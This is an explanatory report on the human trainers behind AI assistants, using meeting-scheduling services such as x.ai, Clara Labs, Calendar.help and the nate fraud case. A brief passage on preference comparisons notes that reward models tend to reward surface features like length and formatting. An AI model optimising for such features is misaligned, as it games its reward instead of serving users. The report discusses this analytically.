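# Human labour in training and evaluating AI assistants for ambiguous real-world tasks

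## What do human trainers do, and why do ambiguous tasks need them?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks, such as drafting a report, booking a table or arranging a meeting. Most of them run on large language models, which learn by finding patterns in huge amounts of text. That text contains few examples of an assistant handling a task well, so the companies that build assistants pay people to write such examples and to judge the software's attempts. A *human trainer* is anyone paid to produce or judge the examples from which an AI system learns. The industry also calls these people annotators, labellers, raters or tutors.

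Much of this work exists because people describe what they want incompletely. An *underspecified task* is a request that lacks necessary information, so the assistant must infer it or ask. Most requests are like this, and usually it does no harm. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a complete description of a picture might have to be as detailed as its pixels, and that people almost never need one. Omissions cause problems when the missing details matter to the person asking.

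### One request and its gaps

Suppose a user types, "Can you set up coffee with Sam next week?" A secretary of ten years' standing would just do it. Software that has only the sentence, a calendar and an address book faces a list of gaps:

- Which Sam? The address book may hold three.
- Which days? If the message arrives on a Sunday, "next week" could start tomorrow or in eight days.
- Where: near the user's office, near Sam's, or on a video call that both of them call coffee?
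- How long?
- Whose time zone, if Sam is travelling?
- Is it a real invitation at all?

Isaacs and Clark (1990), in *Ostensible invitations*, studied remarks such as "Let's do lunch sometime", which both sides can understand as a friendly gesture rather than a real invitation. They had students report sincere and insincere invitations from their own lives. Where the situation did not already fix a time and place, the inviter left the arrangements vague in 11 of 16 insincere invitations and 3 of 40 genuine ones. The students reconstructed the conversations from memory, so the numbers may partly reflect how people think an insincere invitation ought to sound. If Sam wrote "we should get coffee sometime" and the user forwarded the message to the assistant without comment, the right response may be a warm reply that doesn't suggest a date. Asking Sam would not help, because on Isaacs and Clark's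 definition, the person making such an invitation cannot honestly answer yes or no to "Do you really mean it?"

Asking the user would fill most of the other gaps, but six questions about one coffee would be maddening. Pranav M R and colleagues calculate the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best result it can expect by acting at once. In an invented example, inviting the right Sam is worth 1 and inviting the wrong Sam is worth 0. If the user sees one Sam every month and has met the other once, a guess might be right nine times in ten. Guessing is then worth 0.9 and asking is worth 1, so the question adds 0.1. If the two Sams are equally likely, it adds 0.5. A question adds nothing if its answer wouldn't change what the assistant does. The formula leaves out the user's irritation, which the researchers account for separately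 by limiting how many questions a user will answer.

Developers' own rulebooks describe the same balance. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape its assistant Claude, want Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and to avoid asking more than necessary on simple tasks. OpenAI (2025), in its Model Spec, wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask questions "as appropriate". Neither document specifies how much asking is necessary or appropriate for coffee with Sam, so somebody has to decide such cases one by one, often enough for a model to learn the pattern.

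### Tasks that a program can check

Unlike the coffee example, a programming exercise such as writing a function that sorts a list of dates can be checked without a person looking at the result. The developer runs the function against a set of tests, and it passes or fails within seconds. Automatic checking suits *reinforcement learning*, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the model is adjusted to favour whatever scored well.

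The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes as a rule of thumb that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. For Wei, a task suits training when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked on a scale. Arranging the coffee does badly on most of these. The user may love a slot at 8 a.m. on Tuesday that Sam hates. It may not be clear whether the meeting was well arranged until the two people have met or failed to meet. A crude test, such as whether the calendar now contains an event called "Coffee", would pass an invitation to the wrong Sam.

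Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that it can't. Code that runs can still be ugly and inefficient, as *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature in The Verge, observes. Even an ambiguous task like scheduling a coffee has parts that a program can easily check, such as whether it falls in the right week and clashes with nothing. People have to judge the rest, which is a lot in office work. No universal test exists for whether a legal brief or a consulting analysis is good, so according to *Feeding the machine* AI companies pay thousands of lawyers, consultants and other professionals to write down what counts as a job well done. A survey of the research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), likewise finds that training on automatic checks alone fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks.

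Greater intelligence may not remove a model's need for human judgement. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective success criteria, such as mathematics. Elsewhere, it argues, what counts as helpful depends on context and values, and intelligence alone is not enough for a model to know which trade-offs to make. That seems right for the coffee example, because even a very intelligent assistant would need information about the user to know how they feel about 8 a.m.

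Pranav M R and colleagues built a partial workaround, though. They started from a complete description of a task, hid some of its details, and had a model rewrite the rest as a natural request. The assistant could then question a simulated user, played by another model that had the full description. Because the researchers knew what they had hidden, a model could score the assistant on the share of missing details it recovered. In the coffee example, a researcher would start with "Sam Ortiz, half an hour, Thursday morning, the café downstairs", delete the surname and the day, and check whether the assistant recovers them.

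The researchers tried this on image generation and then tested the trained assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. Users got closer to the picture they wanted, with fewer questions and in less time. So part of an ambiguous task can become checkable, but someone must first supply the complete description. Highly detailed captions already exist for images, but few people have ever written down everything they want from a coffee, and many could not say until they saw the options.

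### What a trainer produces

The simplest thing trainers produce is a *label*, a tag on something that already exists. A trainer might mark "Sam" as a person and "next week" as a date. This is a *microtask*, a small piece of work with a fixed input and output. Labels can also describe the assistant's behaviour. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of AI research agents, sorts responses to vague queries into three kinds: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no sign of noticing the gap. "Which Sam do you mean?" would get the first label, and "I've assumed you mean Sam Ortiz and invited him for Thursday" the second. An invitation sent without comment to the first Sam in the address book would get the third. A trainer could do this sorting, but the study uses an *AI judge*, a model that grades another model's output.

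For a *demonstration*, the trainer writes an example answer and the AI learns to imitate it. A demonstration for the coffee request might read: "Do you mean Sam Ortiz? If so, you're both free on Tuesday and Thursday after ten, and I'd suggest half an hour at the café downstairs." This answer asks only the essential question and fills the other gaps with a proposal the user can reject. A magazine article excerpted on the blog beSpacific credits ChatGPT's fluency to thousands of people who wrote examples of what a helpful assistant would say and graded its best responses.

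Grading answers is quicker than writing them. In a *preference comparison*, the trainer sees two answers and picks the better one. Say one answer books Thursday at ten with Sam Ortiz and reports back, while the other asks which Sam the user means and offers two times. Many trainers would choose the question, but one who can see that the user has had coffee with Sam Ortiz every month for a year might well choose the booking. Developers use large numbers of these choices to train a *reward model*, which then scores new answers automatically. One weakness of this method is that a choice doesn't record the trainer's reasons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to focus on surface features such as length and formatting.

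A *rubric* puts the reasons in writing. Gunjal and colleagues, who work at the data company Scale AI, define it as a set of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight, and the score as the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. A trainer might draw up this one for the coffee:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Identifies the right Sam, or asks which one | 5 |
| Proposes a time next week when the user is free | 3 |
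| Suggests a place and a length | 1 |
| Asks no more than two questions | 1 |

An assistant that confidently books a free slot at a sensible café with the wrong Sam would score 5 out of 10. Giving half marks for a meeting with the wrong person suggests that the weights need changing, and noticing this is also part of the trainer's job. Gunjal and colleagues also observe that an automatic check is a rubric with a single criterion. Both the programming exercise and the coffee booking can therefore be graded with rubrics, but the booking needs more criteria, several of which only a person can write sensibly.

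Rubrics often accompany a *training environment*, a simulated workplace or piece of software in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. According to *Feeding the machine*, some environments clone commercial products such as the food-delivery app DoorDash, and many imitate a particular company's internal systems. An environment for the coffee task would need a fake calendar, a fake inbox and a fake Sam who answers email.

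### Training, evaluation and live work

All of these products can be used for *training*, which changes the model. The same comparison or rubric can also be used for *evaluation*, which measures how good the model is without changing it. In *live work*, the software has failed or is unsure, and a person finishes the job for a real user, such as Sam, who is waiting. If someone corrects a botched reply about the coffee, the correction is training if it goes into a file of examples for the next version of the model, evaluation if it only adds to a count of errors, and live work if it goes to Sam.

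People confuse the three easily, partly because companies do. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, drew on interviews and a survey of online workers in France to separate preparing an AI system, checking its output, and standing in for it, which they call impersonation. Their cases overlap. One worker spent six months comparing recordings of people talking to a voice assistant with the assistant's own transcripts. Her corrections exposed its mistakes and also became material for fixing them. At Julie Desk, a French company whose assistant scheduled meetings by email, operators approved every reply before it went out, which is checking and live work at once. (x.ai, founded in 2014, sold a similar service. It has no connection with Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok.)

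Live work can be a microtask or a *macrotask*. In a microtask, a person does one small step, such as picking out the date in Sam's reply, and the software then continues by itself. In a macrotask, a skilled person takes over a whole case and decides how to finish it. Passing a case from software to a person, or from one person to a more skilled one, is called *escalation*.

Whether people train an assistant or step in to do its work live affects what a user can conclude about the software. Tubaro and colleagues report that in May 2019 people were placing up to a quarter of the calls for Google Duplex, an assistant that phoned restaurants to reserve tables, so a successful booking did not show a diner that the software had made the call. The difference also affects cost, since a developer can spread the cost of training over every later request but must pay for live work each time a person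 steps in.

### From developer to worker

The developer of an assistant often never meets the people who train it. It buys from a *data vendor*, a company that recruits trainers and sells their output to AI developers. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are prominent ones. Dzieza (2023), in *AI Is a Lot of Work*, describes several forms: outsourcing firms with offices like call centres, open websites where anyone can pick up small tasks, and services such as Scale's, which anyone can join but which require exams and monitor performance. The chain can have extra links. *Feeding the machine* recounts how Scale asked Mercor, then in effect a staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. When the engineers complained about missing pay, Mercor's founder decided to cut Scale out. (Surge faces a lawsuit in California over *misclassification*, which means treating a worker as an independent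 contractor when the law makes them an employee.)

People who check chatbots' output earn more than data annotators in Nairobi or Bogotá and far less than the engineers in California who design the models, according to a passage from The Guardian reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

The chain that passes instructions down to workers and finished data back up involves a good deal of secrecy. Dzieza found that most workers on a site called Remotasks did not know that it belonged to Scale, and that projects had names like Pillbox Bratwurst. The instructions also have gaps. Dzieza signed up for a job labelling clothes in photographs and had to work out that a shirt's reflection in a mirror counts as a shirt. Successive clarifications had expanded the manual to 43 pages. A trainer given the coffee request and a guideline like "prefer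 the more helpful answer" is in much the same position, because the developer has handed over an underspecified task and the trainer may have nobody to ask.

Some vendors did live work for users before they entered this business. *Feeding the machine* reports that Invisible Technologies began about ten years earlier as a personal-assistant bot that passed its users' tasks to workers overseas. Its revenue rose sharply when AI developers hired those workers to produce training data.

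## What happened when companies used human trainers to teach software to schedule meetings?

Like Invisible Technologies, several start-ups in the mid-2010s hired people to help a software assistant, in their case one that arranged meetings. Scheduling looked like a good first job for software because nearly everyone dislikes it, it happens in email that a program can read, and most of the messages are about who will meet, when, where and for how long. Outsiders soon began asking whether the workers were teaching the software or doing its job.

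### How x.ai's trainers worked

Dennis Mortensen co-founded x.ai and ran it from New York. Customers chose whether its assistant was called Amy or Andrew Ingram. A customer who wanted to meet someone copied the assistant into an email, and the assistant then wrote to that person to settle the time. Amy was convincing enough that a reporter for MIT Technology Review needed a couple of emails to realise that the Amy arranging a call with Mortensen was a program (*Is Now a Good Time to Meet Your New Virtual Assistant*, 2015). The host of a later interview with Mortensen, published by Indicative, knew Amy was a program because the email signature disclosed it.

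According to a 2018 report in Wired, x.ai spent three years and $30 million on research before it launched its assistant, which had handled 10 million emails by the time of the report. Much of the difficulty was in converting emails into a form a calendar program could use. Software of that period could not act on a sentence like "Thursday after ten is good, but could we do a call instead?" It needed the day, earliest start and type of meeting in separate, fixed fields. Trainers read each email and dragged its words into templates. For example, "Thursday" and "after ten" might go into a template for availability, and "a call" into one for the kind of meeting. With enough emails sorted this way, the software could learn to fill in the fields by itself.

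Some emails did not fit the templates. One in Wired's account gave a "recurring availability" with a hole in it. Here is an invented message of the same shape: "I'm free Tuesdays and Thursdays from 1 to 5, except that I pick up my daughter at 3 on Thursdays." Suppose the template for recurring availability has slots for the days, the start and the end. Tuesday, Thursday, 1 and 5 drop neatly into place, and the daughter has nowhere to go. The trainer can then do one of several things:

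- Leave the exception out. Amy may then propose Thursday at 3, the one time the sender ruled out.
- Split Thursday into two windows, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. The sender never said when the pick-up ends, so the trainer has made up the 4.
- Drop Thursday altogether. Everything Amy offers will then be possible, but the meeting may slip by days because half of the sender's free time has vanished.

A trainer's decision about how to avoid the middle of Thursday afternoon matters more than a secretary's, because the software learns from it. If one trainer splits the day around that time and another drops the whole day, the software gets conflicting examples of how to handle the same kind of sentence. Somebody therefore had to pick one treatment and write it into the guidelines.

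Liying Wang, the vice-president in charge of AI training at x.ai, designed the tools trainers used to label emails, the quality checks on their labels and the guidelines they followed. Amanda Mulay, who recruited for companies backed by the venture firm Lerer Hippeau, interviewed her about the job. Wang had studied existentialism and literary theory at Cornell and had later run the human annotation for several machine-learning products at Facebook. People were surprised that someone in her role had no background in programming, but she regarded the work as "basically a linguistics challenge".

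Mortensen's favourite hard cases were also about language. He gave Business Insider the example of someone who writes that they would love to chat today, but things have taken a turn and "we should get a coffee in the future". A person reads that as a polite cancellation. A program that looks for dates and meeting types finds "today", "coffee" and "the future", and might start looking for a free slot. The message resembles the insincere invitations that Isaacs and Clark studied, and the correct label depends on the writer's intention, which the words do not state. Tom Blomfield of the bank Monzo, a satisfied customer, told Business Insider that Amy was very good at one-to-one meetings but less so when several people or a human assistant took part. Mortensen replied, "There's still ambiguity and we're still training on that."

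### More trainers, not fewer

x.ai used more trainers over time, although one might expect it to have needed fewer if they were teaching the software. Business Insider counted 39 trainers among the company's 93 employees, all of them in its New York offices. The notes to a podcast interview, O'Reilly's *Dennis Mortensen on email bots*, gave a round figure of 40. Wired reported in 2018 that the company had 53 employees, plus 105 trainers in the Philippines.

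Excluding trainers, x.ai had 54 people in Business Insider's report and 53 in Wired's. The rest of the company therefore seems to have stayed the same size while the training staff grew to more than two and a half times its earlier size. That growth is awkward for a product sold on the claim that software did the work, but it doesn't prove that the software had failed to learn. If the number of emails had grown tenfold over the same period, 105 trainers would mean that each email took far less human time than before. Wired's figure of 10 million emails is a running total, so it can't be used to work out how many emails a trainer saw in a day or what share went through without a person.

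The share of requests that software completes without human help is usually called the *automation rate*. It would be the most useful figure to have for every company in this section, but where it is available at all, it tends to come from an anonymous source or, in one case, a criminal indictment.

### Were the trainers running the service?

In 2016 Ellen Huet of Bloomberg talked to people who had worked behind the scheduling assistants at x.ai and its competitor Clara Labs. Big Medium's *The Humans Hiding Behind the Chatbots*, a commentary on Huet's report, describes their job as reviewing the software's answers "and frequently stepping in to provide their own". Calvin, a former x.ai trainer, told Huet he sat at a computer for up to 12 hours a day. Another was so bored that he looked forward to a bot taking over.

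Mortensen and Wang maintained that trainers taught the system and did not operate it. Wang's account to Mulay is the more detailed. When the software had low confidence in its reading of an email, it sent the trainers a labelling task. Their label went back into the machine's training, so that it could handle similar emails with more confidence in future. The tasks were small and specific, and "humans don't ever decide how Amy will respond to a given email". Nor, according to Wang, did they take any part in the actual scheduling. (The interviewer worked for one of x.ai's investors and was not there to cross-examine.)

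The accounts may conflict partly because they describe different periods. Wang joined after x.ai's second large funding round and designed the labelling system described in the interview. Huet's sources had left by 2016 and may have been remembering an earlier, more improvised arrangement. Some of the conflict may also come from treating two companies as one. Clara's staff were openly part of the service, so a statement that people supplied their own answers could be true of Clara but less true of x.ai.

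Calvin's words support both sides. He spent his days "clicking and highlighting phrases", which matches Wang's description of what trainers did. But he also complained of single cases in which a person was "demanding something we couldn't provide". That would be an odd worry for a trainer who only labelled text for a future version of the software, because he would have no customers to disappoint.

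The most telling evidence is that a journalist who tried the service from London often received Amy's emails only in the afternoon, when the working day began in New York. Business Insider attributed this to the trainers all working in New York. If they had only been preparing training data, their hours would not have affected when emails were sent. The delay suggests that when the software was unsure about an email, the reply waited for a person to label it. This was one customer's experience, and a slow mail server could also cause delays, but those delays would be unlikely to match New York office hours.

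If that is right, the trainers were running part of the service even if Wang's description is accurate in every detail. They did live work in the form of microtasks, and the same label that released a reply to a waiting customer then went into the training data. Microsoft's experimental assistant Calendar.help divided up scheduling in a similar way, and its researchers were open about it. Wang's claim that nobody decided how Amy would respond is also true only in a narrow sense. Once a trainer has marked "we should get a coffee in the future" as a cancellation, the software may choose the wording of the reply, but the trainer has decided that no meeting will take place.

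### The sale of x.ai

According to the Indicative interview, x.ai had raised $44 million. Bizzabo, which makes software for running conferences and other events, bought it in May 2021. Globes reported in *Bizzabo buys second company within month* (2021) that the companies did not reveal the price, and guessed that it was "probably relatively small".

x.ai described 2020 as its best year ever, with 363% more users and 182% more meetings, in a statement that its investor FirstMark reprinted in *Congratulations x.ai! Acquired by Bizzabo* (2021). These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting numbers. If both describe growth in the yearly totals, the average user arranged about 40% fewer meetings than the year before.

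Within months the two companies decided to shut the standalone product and build its scheduling into Bizzabo's events platform. The founder's notice to customers, *Scheduling Tool Will Be Sunset* (2021), gave 31 October 2021 as the last day of service, offered refunds and suggested alternatives. It called the product a "scheduling tool" and mentioned neither Amy nor the trainers. It is unclear whether the cost of the trainers influenced the sale, because neither statement discusses it. The product had paying customers, and the notice's description of it as a "healthy commercial business" may be accurate.

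### Clara Labs and Facebook M

Clara Labs sold nearly the same product as x.ai, an assistant that customers copied into their emails, but never aimed to remove people from the work. Software handled about a quarter of the tasks and people did the rest. Its prices allowed for this labour. Plans ran from $99 for 35 meetings to $399 for 110, so a customer who used the full allowance paid $2.83 a meeting on the small plan and $3.63 on the large one. An email like the one about the daughter and the Thursday pick-up was not a great problem for Clara Labs, because a person could read and understand it.

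Clara relied on human staff, so it gave up the main advantage of software, which is that each additional customer costs almost nothing to serve. In exchange, it could promise to get meetings scheduled without first having to build software that fully understood language. It also had less reason to be evasive about its staff, since customers were paying for them. The arrangement makes sense as long as scheduling a meeting is worth more than three dollars of somebody's time, as it surely is for many executives and recruiters who dread doing it themselves.

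Facebook's free assistant, M, worked inside the Messenger app and handled many kinds of requests, so its job was far more open-ended than Amy's. Human operators supervised the software and intervened when it went wrong (The Next Web, 2018). Facebook first released M to a limited group in the San Francisco Bay Area, about 2,000 people by most reports. It planned to have the software learn from the operators until it relied on them less, and then to offer M to everyone. Instead, the company said "we learned a lot" and closed M in January 2018.

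The 30% automation figure often cited for M deserves some caution because it appears to come from a single unnamed source in The Verge's report of the closure, who estimated that M never exceeded that level. The Next Web points out that Facebook did not say whether M ever became able to work without people. The estimate also leaves open what counted as automated. Requests that the software completed alone could easily have been counted together with those it completed after an operator approved each message.

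Even if the estimate is too low, M would have needed too many operators to serve all of Facebook's roughly 2 billion users. If one operator could look after 100 users without help from software, which is a generous assumption, serving everybody would take 20 million operators. Automating 30% of the work would reduce that to 14 million, and automating 99% would still leave 200,000. Clara could operate with a low automation rate because each new customer brought in money to pay for more staff. M had no such income, so it needed software that could work with almost no human help, on a wider range of tasks than any scheduling company had attempted.

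### What language models changed

Richard Hollingsworth and his brother Archie started an agency for human executive assistants in 2016, when x.ai and Clara were at their height. Richard recalled in *From $1M to $10M ARR in 6 Months*, an interview with Madrona, one of their investors, that they had meant the agency as a platform for an AI product from the start, but judged that the technology wasn't there yet. GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, changed their minds. In March 2024 the brothers and an engineer, Matt Ffrench, founded Fyxer AI, which sorts a user's email, drafts replies and takes notes in meetings.

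Fyxer adapts a language model that another company built, so it started with an ability that x.ai had spent years trying to develop. A general language model can already interpret the message about the Thursday pick-up without anyone dragging words into templates. According to TechCrunch's *Why AI startups are taking data into their own hands*, Fyxer settled on an array of small models, each with tightly focused training data.

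In Fyxer's early days, executive assistants sometimes outnumbered engineers and managers four to one, Hollingsworth told TechCrunch. That ratio was higher than x.ai's in 2018, when it had two trainers for every employee, though Fyxer was tiny. Hollingsworth told Madrona that the whole team numbered four at the start of 2025, so the assistants presumably came from the agency or worked on contract and were not counted as staff.

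Fyxer hired experienced assistants because, Hollingsworth told TechCrunch, the models had to learn something as basic as which emails call for a reply. While x.ai's trainers had marked which words in a message were the date, Fyxer's assistants judged whether the message needed an answer at all, which depends on who sent it, what the boss is busy with and how rude it would be to stay silent. Language models now did most of the reading, so the company needed people who had spent years deciding what an executive can safely ignore. Such people are harder to find than trainers who highlight dates, since almost any careful reader can learn to do that.

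The agency also supplied detailed records of assistants' work, which x.ai never had. Its assistants had logged and timed every task, for a total of more than 500,000 hours by Fyxer's count. Ffrench used the logs to identify which tasks took the most time and were therefore worth automating first. The assistants then recorded their screens as they worked so that he could see and copy each step. The recordings showed what good assistants did, so none of them had to imagine how an ideal assistant would behave and write it down.

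Hollingsworth says Fyxer succeeded because its rivals collected too much data and chose it too loosely. He told TechCrunch that how well a model performs depends on how good its data is, not on how much of it there is. Over time he came to prefer smaller, more carefully chosen datasets. He also regards the trainers as the company's best protection against competitors, since anyone can build on an open model but few can find expert annotators. He has just raised money on the strength of his data, so he has reason to think this. But Fyxer kept the annotation in-house when it could have bought it from a data vendor, which suggests that he means it.

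Fyxer reports that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, rose from $1 million in January 2025 to $35 million in February 2026. By then it had more than 100 staff and over 100,000 users. It now sells itself as an assistant for whole teams that deal with clients, with shared spaces where colleagues can follow each account. The company still uses human trainers, and in *Our mission* it advertises a "Human Data team" that trains the models daily.

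Those figures come to roughly $350 a year for each user. Clara's smallest plan would have cost about $1,200 a year if a customer bought 35 meetings every month. The comparison is rough because the two services do different things, but one would expect Clara to have been more expensive because it paid people for live work, while Fyxer pays them for training.

Part of the saving also comes from moving the last check to the customer. Amy wrote directly to Sam, so any mistake went straight to a stranger. Fyxer drafts a message for the user to read before it goes out. If the tone or the day is wrong, the user can fix it in ten seconds at no cost to Fyxer. This arrangement is sensible, but it makes the product's reliability hard to judge from outside. Fyxer reports that 81% of its users save more than an hour a day, but that figure does not show how many drafts they had to rewrite.

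Howie, a scheduling service launched in 2025, has returned to something like x.ai's arrangement. It arranges meetings by email and sends uncertain cases to people. Its language models are far better than x.ai's were, but it probably keeps people for much the same reason. Users don't review what the assistant writes to third parties in their name, and even a small share of wrong bookings would drive customers away. Better models leave fewer uncertain cases, but those that remain are the hardest to settle from the text alone, such as whether the person who wrote "we should get coffee sometime" wants a meeting.

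### nate and concealed human work

The scheduling companies argued about what their trainers did, but they admitted to having them. Other firms have been accused of hiding their workers altogether. Slashdot's *Some Startups Have Worked Out It's Cheaper and Easier To Get Humans* (2018) quotes a Guardian passage about Spinvox, which critics accused in 2008 of using people in overseas call centres instead of machines to turn voicemails into text messages. The case over nate, a shopping app, has gone furthest in court.

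Albert Saniger founded nate in 2018. A user who saw a pair of shoes on any retailer's website could tap "buy" in the app, and nate would choose the size, enter the address and card details and confirm the order. Saniger told investors that AI did this. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged him with securities and wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, sued him. The account below is theirs, and he denies it.

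According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, nate's actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre, known as "purchasing assistants", typed in the orders. The company bought AI technology from another firm and hired data scientists to develop it, but the software never completed purchases consistently.

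The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) describes how an outsider could underestimate how much of the work people did. In February 2020, an investor's employee asked Saniger how often a human needed to get involved. He answered that success rates ranged from 93% to 97%, and were above 99% for the most important shops and customers. His figures excluded failed cards and out-of-stock items, which made them sound like a careful engineering estimate. Within weeks, two investors put in $4 million each. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order by hand at the time.

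A test purchase would not have exposed this, because the goods arrived. Saniger allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test orders went through, and gave them a list of "VIP" email addresses so that workers would handle investors' later orders promptly. He restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. In June 2021, the month nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee confirmed to him in a message that the rate was "essentially zero".

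That autumn, as the holiday season approached, nate began using bots, simple programs that follow fixed steps on websites they were programmed for. The bots completed a significant share of orders. Saniger had warned early investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design.

In June 2022 the news site The Information cast doubt on nate's technology. According to *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Saniger allegedly responded that nate relied on people only for payment risks, labelling data, training the software and completing purchases in a few "edge cases". This matters for the argument about x.ai because almost any company with human trainers might describe itself in those words, and at many of them the description would be true. An investor or customer cannot tell whether it is true without seeing the automation rate and knowing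 how the company calculates it.

The company could not raise another funding round and closed in January 2023. The SEC says investors lost tens of millions of dollars. The charges concern what Saniger told them; employing people to place orders was legal. There would have been little to prosecute if he had sold nate the way Clara sold its assistant, with the staff included in the price.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reported that he was released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. In mid-2026, Quinn Emanuel described both cases as still at an early stage, with pretrial motions in the criminal case due in September and a status conference set for 5 November 2026. According to the firm, this is the first case over claims about AI to head for trial, as earlier defendants settled or pleaded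 guilty.

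## How much human time does it take to schedule one meeting?

Scheduling one meeting took about 13 minutes of paid work at Microsoft in 2016, before large language models. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) reports the measurements behind that figure, and notes that services such as x.ai and Clara Labs had shared very little about how they worked. Current assistants need far less help to read an email, but the study is still useful because it recorded how the workers spent their time. They spent much of it on problems that had little to do with understanding language.

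Users copied Calendar.help's assistant, Cal, into their emails, much as x.ai's customers did with Amy. Cal sent the other person a list of times when the user was free (the researchers call this list a ballot), read the reply, followed up with anyone who hadn't answered, and sent the invitation.

### Three tiers

Behind Cal was a fixed sequence of steps, such as working out whether an email was about a new meeting, who should attend, how long it should last and which times on the ballot suited the invitee. Each step was a microtask, and the system had three ways of getting it done:

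1. Software tried first, using simple rules or a trained model.
2. If the software had low confidence in its answer, or if nobody had automated that step yet, the microtask went to a worker who needed no scheduling expertise. The worker saw instructions, the email and a set of possible answers, one of which was a button marked "I can't answer".
3. If the worker pressed that button, or if events took a turn that the sequence didn't allow for, the whole request became a macrotask for an experienced scheduler. This person saw every message so far and an anonymised version of the user's calendar, and could write to anyone involved, cancel the meeting or put the case back in the queue to wait for a reply.

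Suppose Cal offers Sam three possible times for coffee. If Sam replies "Thursday works", a worker just ticks the box for Thursday. If Sam instead asks to bring a colleague and meet in Leeds, none of the boxes fit, so the request goes to the scheduler.

The first tier did little at this stage because the versions in the study had limited machine learning in live use. People therefore still worked on most requests that never became macrotasks, so the share of these requests is not an automation rate. In practice, the same workers did both the microtasks and the macrotasks, from separate queues.

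### Four deployments

| Deployment | Dates | Workers | Users | Meetings | Emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | April 2015 | 6 | 11 | 146 | 2,638 |
| Usability study | June to September 2015 | 6 | 24 | 124 | 1,723 |
| First field release | November 2015 to March 2016 | 7 | 65 | 918 | 8,884 |
| Second field release | April to August 2016 | 7 | 178 | 1,626 | 15,659 |

The first deployment had no scheduling software. Six freelance assistants shared an inbox and answered as Cal so that the researchers could see what people would ask for. Participants in the first two rounds received $100 and had to schedule at least five meetings a week, which makes their enthusiasm hard to judge. Users in the field releases, inside a multinational company of about 100,000 employees, were not paid.

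Detailed timing data exist only for the last release. Its 178 users made 1,894 requests, but the ten busiest users made more than half of them. Many participants were recruiters arranging calls with candidates, and 84% of requests were for meetings between two people. The averages below therefore mostly describe simple meetings. A service that mainly scheduled committee meetings across several time zones would have needed more labour per meeting.

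### Where the 13 minutes went

Microtasks alone were enough for 39% of requests, which took 2.6 minutes of work on average. The other 61% needed a macrotask at some point and took 19.3 minutes, of which about 16 went on the macrotask and the rest on microtasks. The average request therefore took:

0.39 × 2.6 + 0.61 × 19.3 = 12.8 minutes

At an illustrative wage of $15 an hour, that is $3.20. The requests that escalated account for 92% of the time.

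Cranshaw and colleagues also counted the reasons for escalation, and one request could have several. In 32% of escalations an invitee had sent several replies or an unexpected one. In 27% nobody could agree on any of the proposed times, and in 26% an invitee had not answered. Workers gave up on a microtask much less often, in 8% of escalations when reading a reply to the ballot, 7% when proposing times and 2% when working out who should attend. Better reading would have helped with some of the unexpected replies, but not when invitees didn't answer or had no free time in common.

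Microsoft probably paid more than $3.20. Counting the time spent on requests that never led to a meeting, each scheduled meeting took 14.9 minutes of work, or $3.72 at $15 an hour. (Cranshaw and colleagues give the completion rate as 82%, but 1,626 meetings from 1,894 requests is 86%. They may have divided by the number of invitees, 1,981, which gives 82%.) The $15 rate was also the bottom of the pay range in the first deployment, and by the last one the workers came from a staffing company and received benefits.

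Waiting time could matter more than either. The workers watched the queues in shifts and earned an hourly wage whether or not a request came in. The requests in the last release add up to about 400 hours of work over 20 weeks. If each of the seven workers was on shift for only ten hours a week, Microsoft paid for about 1,400 hours, or nearer $11 a request. A larger service would keep its workers busier, so the cost of waiting time per request should fall as the service grows.

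On these figures, neither Clara's small plan, at $2.83 a meeting, nor its large one, at $3.63, would have covered the labour for a completed meeting, even with no waiting time. But Clara's workers may have been faster or paid less, and its income per meeting would have been higher if customers left part of their allowance unused.

One user of Calendar.help guessed that Cal saved three to five minutes a meeting. If so, Microsoft was using 13 minutes of a worker's time to save about four minutes of a user's, which makes sense only if the user's time is worth more than three times as much. If the worker earned $15 an hour, the user's time would have to be worth about $48 an hour. That isn't hard to meet in a large technology company, and the guess may leave out the effect of being interrupted. It also leaves out the time invitees still spent checking Cal's proposals against their own calendars.

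### What happens if fewer requests escalate?

Macrotasks took most of the time, so reducing their number looks like the best way to cut the cost. Halving their share from 61% to 30.5% would cut the time to 0.695 × 2.6 + 0.305 × 19.3 = 7.7 minutes and the cost to $1.92, a saving of 40%.

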